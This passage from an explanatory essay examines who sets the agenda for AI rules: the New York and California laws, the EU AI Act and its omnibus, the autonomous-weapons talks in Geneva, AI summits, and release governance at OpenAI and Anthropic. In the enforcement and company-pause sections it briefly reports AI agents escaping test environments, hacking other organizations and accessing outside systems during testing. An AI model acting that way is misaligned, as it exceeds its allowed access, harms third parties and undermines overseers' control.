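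They eventually compromised. The new text followed California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee developers. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, writing that she did so "on the basis of this agreement." She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

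A governor who makes the last offer can do better than one who can only sign or veto a bill. In the example above, a legislature that knows the governor's limit passes a bill just below 4. If the governor writes the final text, she can offer 2, her ideal point, and four of the five legislators will accept it because they prefer 2 to nothing. Hochul got less than this because legislators made her strengthen her first offer. She also had to sign first and trust them to pass the amendments. They had a reason to keep their word, because they would need her signature on their other bills.

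Hochul had a ready-made alternative because California had already passed SB 53. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 thus indirectly affected New York's law, even though New Yorkers don't elect California's governor and their legislature had approved a stricter bill.

### Using a ballot measure to bargain

Californians can bypass the legislature and the governor's veto by collecting signatures to put a measure on the ballot. For 2026, a new statute needed 546,651 valid signatures and a constitutional amendment needed about 875,000. Voters can't amend the measure, so its sponsor is an agenda setter under a closed rule.

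A ballot initiative can be useful to its sponsors even if it never reaches a vote. Sponsors may withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it if the legislature passes an acceptable bill. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, withdrew a privacy initiative on the day that California enacted a privacy law. Legislators who disliked his initiative had a reason to pass a bill because they could no longer count on keeping existing law by doing nothing. A campaign would have been expensive and voters might have rejected the initiative, which gave Mactaggart a reason to settle.

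A company can use the same method to keep rules weak. Suppose existing law is at 0, the five-member legislature is likely to adopt 5 soon, and a company wants 1. The company could ask voters to approve a 3, which is stricter than it wants but weaker than what the legislature would adopt. If later changes need a two-thirds vote, four of the five legislators must agree, and Members 1 and 3 won't support anything stricter than 3, so the legislature can't move to 5.

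Some critics suspected OpenAI of doing this. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a bill to protect children from chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Common Sense then planned a ballot measure with new restrictions, and OpenAI planned a rival that mostly repeated existing law. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win, CalMatters (2026) reported. OpenAI's measure could therefore have canceled the stricter one even if a majority of voters had approved both.

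On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The merged version dropped a ban on cellphones in schools and a clause that would have let families sue AI companies over harm from chatbots. Both sponsors said they might withdraw it if lawmakers acted. LAist quoted a critic who thought OpenAI wanted the measure because changing it later would take two-thirds of the legislature. The sponsors presented it as the strongest protection for children in the country. Some of its rules, such as a ban on advertising aimed at children, went beyond OpenAI's first proposal.

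OpenAI gave up the plan within weeks. On February 12, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed its decision to drop the initiative (Fairplay, 2026). But in March, Decrypt reported that more than two dozen organizations had asked OpenAI to fully withdraw the measure and dissolve its ballot committee while lawmakers worked on a bill. Keeping the committee would have made the campaign easier to revive, so legislators would have had to take the threat more seriously.

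### Why the European Commission's proposals are hard to change

In the EU, only the European Commission can propose most laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments, can ask the Commission for a proposal, as can a million citizens through a petition. The Commission has to explain a refusal but doesn't have to propose anything.

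Parliament and the Council must both approve a Commission proposal. The Council normally needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But the Council can amend the proposal against the Commission's will only if all 27 governments agree. This makes it easier for governments to accept the Commission's text than to change it.

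Suppose, leaving Parliament out for now, that the five-member body is the Council, the default is 0, and a proposal needs four votes to pass but five to amend. A lenient Commission proposes 2. Members 3, 5, 7 and 9 would all prefer 3, and their four votes could pass it if the Commission proposed it. But they can't amend the proposal to 3 because Member 1 refuses to make it any stricter. They accept 2 because they prefer it to the default.

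A strict Commission that wants 8 can't get it because Members 1 and 3 would vote no. It can get almost 6, the point at which Member 3 would rather keep the default. Changing only the Commission's preferences therefore moves the law from 2 to nearly 6. If four members could amend the text, they would change the lenient Commission's proposal of 2, but the strict Commission's proposal would pass unchanged because only three members want to loosen it.

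Parliament weakens the Commission's advantage because it can propose amendments by majority vote, although the Council needs unanimity to accept them if the Commission objects. The unanimity rule does not apply in conciliation, a formal last round of negotiation that the institutions now rarely use. The Commission also often accepts changes it dislikes because it usually wants a law to pass. The unanimity rule matters mainly because it strengthens the Commission's position in negotiations.

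### Negotiations behind closed doors

Most of those talks are "trilogues," private meetings among small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament and the Council each settle a position first. The negotiators then work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's text and one for the compromise. Parliament and the Council can still reject the resulting deal, but reopening one part may undo the rest, so members usually vote on the whole package.

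Trilogues resemble the conference committees that Shepsle and Weingast studied in the US Congress. Negotiators defend the privacy of trilogues because it lets them make tentative concessions without facing immediate criticism at home. But outsiders, and many members of Parliament, may not learn what their side gave up until it is too late to object. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that Parliament can't, as a general rule, keep secret the fourth column of the negotiating documents, which shows the proposed compromise text. Even so, people who request it may get it only after the talks have moved on.

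### The AI Act and its code of practice

The history of the AI Act shows that proposal power has limits. The Commission's April 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The Council and Parliament added such rules after these models became important. In November 2023, during the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. That December, negotiators reached a compromise under which all developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have more.

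The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting, independent experts led it, and roughly a thousand people from companies, universities and advocacy groups took part. The final code, published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright and safety. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or try to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

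Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the code's text. Participants could comment on drafts, but the experts decided what to include and the Commission judged whether the result was adequate. The Act gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. A company that delayed the code to avoid regulation might therefore have ended up with rules it had less chance to influence.

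### The omnibus that reopened the Act

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply were running late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay the high-risk rules and change other parts of the Act.

Only the Commission could make this proposal. If Parliament and the Council failed to agree on a change before the deadline, companies would have to obey the rules without finished standards. Legislators who thought this was worse than a delay had a reason to accept the package, even if they disliked other parts of it. The bad default therefore strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, as it did for Oregon's school boards.

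The Commission still didn't get everything it wanted. Under its plan, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. This would have let the Commission influence the starting date as well as the content of the law. The final text instead makes those two deadlines the starting dates, so companies get the longest delay the Commission had proposed, and the Commission can't make the rules apply earlier.

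The omnibus also bans some more uses of AI and expands the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So reopening a law to relax it can give others a chance to tighten other parts of it.

The law firm Garrigues reports that the Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the institutions signed the omnibus on July 8 and published it on July 24, and that it took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

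### Should one body make all the proposals?

The main argument for a single proposer is that it helps keep laws consistent. EU law has to work in 27 countries, and the Commission can check a proposal against existing law before a vote. It has specialist staff, consults affected groups, and normally publishes an assessment of a law's likely effects. A single proposer can also keep legislators from filling a bill with favors for their own constituents. Smaller countries have often supported the Commission's role because they fear that France and Germany would otherwise dominate the agenda.

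But the Commission's sole right to propose EU laws doesn't guarantee coherence or expertise. Its first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, which soon became the most contested subject, and it asked to reopen the Act only 15 months after it entered into force. If the Commission is wrong or isn't interested, nobody else can introduce a better bill. In California, by contrast, State Senator Scott Wiener was able to introduce SB 53 a few months after the governor vetoed his earlier AI bill, SB 1047.

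The Commission can also withdraw a proposal before legislators have acted on it, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected, but Parliament couldn't introduce the same text itself.

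### Choosing which companies to investigate

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can warn it about a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain, but the Commission decides whether to open a case.

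The European Commission's first important choice is whether to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

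The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If it opens a case on that basis and fines the companies, they can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If it doesn't open one, the judges may never rule on how far the exemption reaches.

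## Who sets the agenda for international limits or a pause?

An EU government that loses a vote in the Council still has to obey the law that the others pass. Outside the EU, governments rarely accept that. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and many of the bodies that negotiate treaties work by consensus, which means that they adopt a proposal only if no state objects. One objection keeps the default in place, however many states want to change it. (A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, so consensus is a little easier to reach than a unanimous vote.)

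### Three states and one text

Suppose three states are negotiating limits on a military use of AI, measured on the same scale from 0 to 10. State A, which makes the most advanced systems, would accept anything from 0 to 4. State B would accept 2 to 8. State C would accept 3 to 10 and would prefer no agreement to a weaker one, because it thinks a weak treaty would legitimize the weapons and prevent a stronger one later.

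| How they decide | Texts that can pass |
|---|---|
| All three must accept | 3 to 4 |
| Any two can adopt a text | 2 to 8 |
| B and C negotiate without A | 3 to 8, but A isn't bound |

Under consensus, the chair who drafts the text can move the result by only one point, compared with six under majority rule. But a chair who insists on 5 gets no agreement, so finding the narrow range all three accept is valuable in itself.

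The mandate, which sets what negotiators may discuss, can remove that range. If it allows only voluntary measures, worth 2 at most, C will reject every possible text, and if it requires a ban, A will reject every text. The mandate usually needs consensus too, so any of the three can block a mandate that would lead to an outcome it dislikes.

State A can also bluff. If its diplomats claim that they can't go above 3, the others can't easily check and may settle for 3. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described a version of this as a "two-level game," in which negotiators who are constrained at home can get better terms abroad.

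### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since May 2014. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the lack of results mainly on the rule that decisions require consensus, and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it. The treaty's 2021 review conference ended without agreement after Russia and the United States objected, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

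Much of the argument since then has been about mandates. In 2023 members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature," as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. This let the group start drafting without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States later insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal" because the word was in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to delete the word, which could exclude systems meant to destroy equipment or to injure people without killing them.

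The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft, the "rolling text," in response to comments. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted over 70. The chair's draft gave supporters of a treaty something specific to endorse, but it still needed everyone's consent. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) calls the group's final report heavily watered down.

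### What the November 2026 conference decided

The next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, with Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni as chair. Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted that it had been hard to find a country willing to take the role, which is unsurprising because earlier meetings had often stalled over procedure.

This conference stalled on its first day, when Russia contested the right of observers, including the EU, to speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) reported that a similar Russian objection had forced the members' annual meeting into informal session two years earlier. The agenda and rules of procedure also need consensus, so a state can hold up a meeting before substantive discussion begins.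 In Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules and met informally all week. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported only that some formal meetings were canceled.

A clear majority started the week in favor of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold followed what happened to the wording.

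| Time | Task in the draft |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol," mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
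| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference therefore didn't authorize treaty negotiations. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Thöni called the result a significant achievement. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument, but any member can still block the text in 2028 or refuse to make it binding.

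Løvold plainly favors a treaty, but Reuters and JURIST give the same account of the outcome. His report that delegates suspected Russia of playing a two-level game is harder to assess. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not instructed him to agree to any negotiations. That may have been true, but the statement would have been useful to Russia even if it were false.

The majority conceded so much because its members apparently thought a weak mandate was better than none. The expert group was due to report to this conference, and without a new mandate its work would probably have stopped. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse." In the three-state example, State C would have walked out.

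### Majority votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can vote on the same subject without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on a resolution in the fall, and the full Assembly votes on it in December.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
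|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states backed another UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In the 2023 committee vote, the five votes against came from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China and Israel abstained, Computer Weekly reported.

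These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The coalition counts 98 states that favor a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, far fewer than vote for the resolutions. A government can easily vote for more talks without supporting a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly's majority vote therefore returned the matter to a body where one state can block it.

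The resolutions did give supporters some control over the agenda. The 2023 resolution put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the following year (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The next one set up talks in New York open to every UN member, including the dozens that don't belong to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

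The Assembly could also go further and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it has done before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Deen reports that states committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this for autonomous weapons if the CCW remains blocked.

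Moving negotiations to another forum gets around a veto, but countries that object can still refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both bans. Supporters argue that such treaties still stigmatize a weapon and make it harder to sell or finance. These effects may be weaker for software, which armies can add to ordinary drones and outsiders can't easily see.

### How summit hosts changed the subject

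At the international AI summits, each government chooses whether to sign a declaration, and one government's refusal doesn't stop the others from signing. The host picks the themes and the guests, and usually leads the drafting.

| Summit | Host's themes | Final text | Which of the US, UK and China signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | All three |
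| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | US and UK |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Called for inclusive and sustainable AI | China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress | Stressed wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | All three |

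Britain invited fewer than 30 countries to Bletchley and kept the program on dangers from the most capable models. France broadened the program to include jobs, culture and the environment, and the word "safety" disappeared from the summit's name. Britain then refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. India, which hosted many more developing countries, made access to AI one of its main themes. In each case the final text followed the host's themes fairly closely.

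More than the host changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before Paris, and his vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. A British host might have struggled to repeat Bletchley that month. Hosts who want every major power to sign a declaration also have to leave out anything one of them would reject, so getting everyone to sign doesn't necessarily show the host's influence.

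A summit host can keep a subject under discussion after its turn ends by setting up an institution to work on it. At Bletchley, governments backed an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the report continued under later hosts who had other priorities.

### Who picks the UN's AI experts and topics?

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General chooses 40 candidates for the panel after an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved António Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so Guterres made his proposal under something like a closed rule, though the resolution limited how many panel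 members could share a nationality.

The panel's experts decide what their reports say, but governments have restricted the subject. The mandate covers only non-military AI and calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel could therefore report that a kind of training is dangerous, but recommending a pause would probably exceed its mandate. The resolution also lists topics for the Dialogue. Its co-chairs, one government representative from a developed country and one from a developing country, publish a summary instead of negotiating a binding text, which gives them some discretion over emphasis.

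These mandates are already in dispute. On November 25, 2026, another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance that touched on both bodies, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before that process's substantive discussions had begun. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the panel's and Dialogue's existing mandates. The draft passed with support from fewer than half of the states taking part because abstentions don't count against a proposal. Russia can use majority votes in New York when it has enough support, even though it uses consensus to block weapons rules in Geneva.

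### Who could call for a pause?

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers know the technology, but they can't put a proposal before other governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't either, and his own plan is for national legislation.

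Britain will be able to set the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The chair can make AI the main subject of months of meetings and write the first draft of an agreement. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. It can sometimes act without full consensus, as in 2025, when the other leaders issued a declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. However, a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

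Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. If the principles do come first, other governments could delay British law by being slow to agree on the compact.

The United States and China could agree on a pause between themselves, since their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed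 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

When each side writes its own account, neither has to accept the other's wording. This makes it easier to announce progress, but it leaves no shared text that either side could accuse the other of breaking. A pause would need a shared text that specifies when the pause begins and how it ends.

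Suppose States A, B and C agree to stop training larger models once AI can do most AI research by itself. Someone has to decide when that has happened. If all three must agree, A can prevent the pause by denying that AI has reached that point, and A's companies hold most of the evidence. If a panel of experts decides, whoever appoints the panel gains influence over when the pause starts. Governments could write a test in advance, but they would still have to decide who runs it.

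The rule for ending a pause matters just as much. If the pause expires after a year unless all three states renew it, A can end it alone. If it lasts until all three agree to lift it, C can prolong it indefinitely. Both rules require unanimity, but what happens without agreement determines which side holds the veto. A may therefore refuse to join a pause with no expiry date, while C may see little value in a pause that has one.

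The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without agreeing on how the pause would end. A year later President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. The Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961, and the Americans followed within weeks. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran specified how sanctions relief could end. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but couldn't use its veto to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, Russia and China couldn't stop it.

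### Does consensus protect weaker states?

Under a consensus rule, a small state has the same formal veto as a superpower, and it may need one. Since 2009, Pakistan has used the rule at another UN disarmament forum to block talks on ending production of nuclear bomb material, because it fears a ban would lock in India's larger stockpile. Countries without advanced AI could similarly worry that a pause would freeze the lead of American and Chinese companies, or that a licensing system would keep powerful models out of their hands. In the November debate over the Russian draft, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI. Consensus also makes the states whose behavior matters most more likely to accept the result.

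But some states can use an equal veto more easily than others. A poor country that blocks something the United States wants may risk losing aid or trade, while the United States risks less by blocking what a poor country wants. Weaker states would also outnumber stronger ones in a majority vote, since most UN members are developing countries. They don't all want the same thing, so a majority could still impose terms that some of them dislike. Those states could refuse to join a treaty adopted by majority vote, though, so they would lose less by giving up the veto than they would inside the EU.

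The stronger objection concerns the default, because a consensus rule protects the states that are content with it. As long as no treaty limits autonomous weapons or frontier AI, those are mainly the states that are ahead and want to keep building. During the overnight talks in Geneva, supporters of a treaty had to win over every opponent, while Russia only had to keep refusing. If a treaty already imposed strict limits and needed consensus to change them, the same rule would protect the states that wanted to keep those limits. But consensus also lets the leading powers block such a treaty, and they have good reason to do so.

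## Who decides inside an AI company whether a model is released?

No treaty or US federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases a new AI model, so the company decides. The biggest developers have published frameworks describing how they decide. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it.

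### From test results to a decision

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff experts assess the catastrophic risks and draft a "Risk Report." Colleagues criticize the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they share the report and their decision with the board promptly after making it.

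Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual models, and the company publishes a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed. A model that only employees use can stay out of public view for longer. If the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

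At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reads both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), top executives can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

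The written steps can stay the same while the people who carry them out change. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The advisory group can weigh only dangers that someone has tested for, so it matters who now does the testing and whom they answer to.

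The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. A model that reaches one of these levels cannot be generally released until a corporate governance body accepts a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The framework names internal councils for this kind of review, not the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

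### When is a halt the default?

If a model crosses no threshold in testing, the frameworks provide no reason to delay, and the company releases it. Halting becomes the default only after the company itself concludes that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

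Companies do sometimes pause their own work. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, after one of its unreleased models accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the pause would last while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework. The pause was probably expensive, but OpenAI could also decide when it had done enough to end it.

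Anthropic used to have a firmer default, a public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

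Two conditional halts remain, both for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

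A close race with one careless rival meets neither condition. Anthropic would say that a halt by one company achieves least in that situation, but the danger may also be greatest then. Both conditions require good evidence about competitors, who keep their work secret. Uncertainty about rivals therefore favors going ahead, whereas under the old promise a company was supposed to wait if it was unsure about its safeguards.

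The policy does limit executives' control in one case. They may want to proceed because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, so one more adds little. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, must both approve the report, and the company cannot proceed if either does nothing.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

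A board's formal powers may be of little use if directors don't know what is happening or can't enforce their decisions. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so investors had no vote and nobody seriously disputed the board's right to remove him. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who removed him soon left the board.

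The directors had struggled to find out whether the company was following its own release procedures. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one of the changes.

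The four directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to organize against them if he found out. They therefore hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and they gave few details afterward. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to lose money from a planned share sale. If the directors had held firm, OpenAI might have lost nearly all its staff.

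According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review for the new board concluded that the old board fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Nobody had proposed stopping a model's release. But a board that tried to block a valuable model would face the same employees and investors who pushed for Altman's return, and it would have to rely on executives for the evidence.

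### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and Altman was initially a member. That September, it became an independent board committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*).

The committee remained in place after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial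 interests when deciding safety questions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they can elect has grown in stages and is now a majority of the board.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
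|---|---|---|
| Propose | Can require safety measures and demand reports from executives | Can call for an outside review of a risk report; only executives propose changes to the safety policy |
| Delay | Can hold back a release until the company deals with a safety concern | No direct power, since an outside review doesn't suspend a release |
| Veto | Can stop any release | Can reject a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals; otherwise none |
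| Directors | Doesn't choose them, though its parent foundation does | Elects and removes a majority |

The Trust has more power than the committee over who runs the company, but less over a particular model. To stop an ordinary release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive, and the company could easily release the model before that happened.

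Neither body has a public record of stopping anything. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's committee, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The Trust gained the right to request outside reviews in April 2026 but had not used it by the August risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An unused veto may still affect decisions, as it did in the five-member body, if executives fix problems in advance to avoid it. Outsiders can't distinguish a committee whose veto works this way from one that approves everything.

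### Can shareholders force a vote on safety?

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, but buyers got little control over the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's investor filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special "Class F" share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes over once enough founders have left. This arrangement protects the founders both from investors who want faster releases and from those who want slower ones. It also means that the Trust's majority on the board doesn't necessarily give it the final say.

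Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to pursue the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, along with shareholders' profits (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The directors may put safety ahead of revenue, but the legal form doesn't require them to hold back any particular model.

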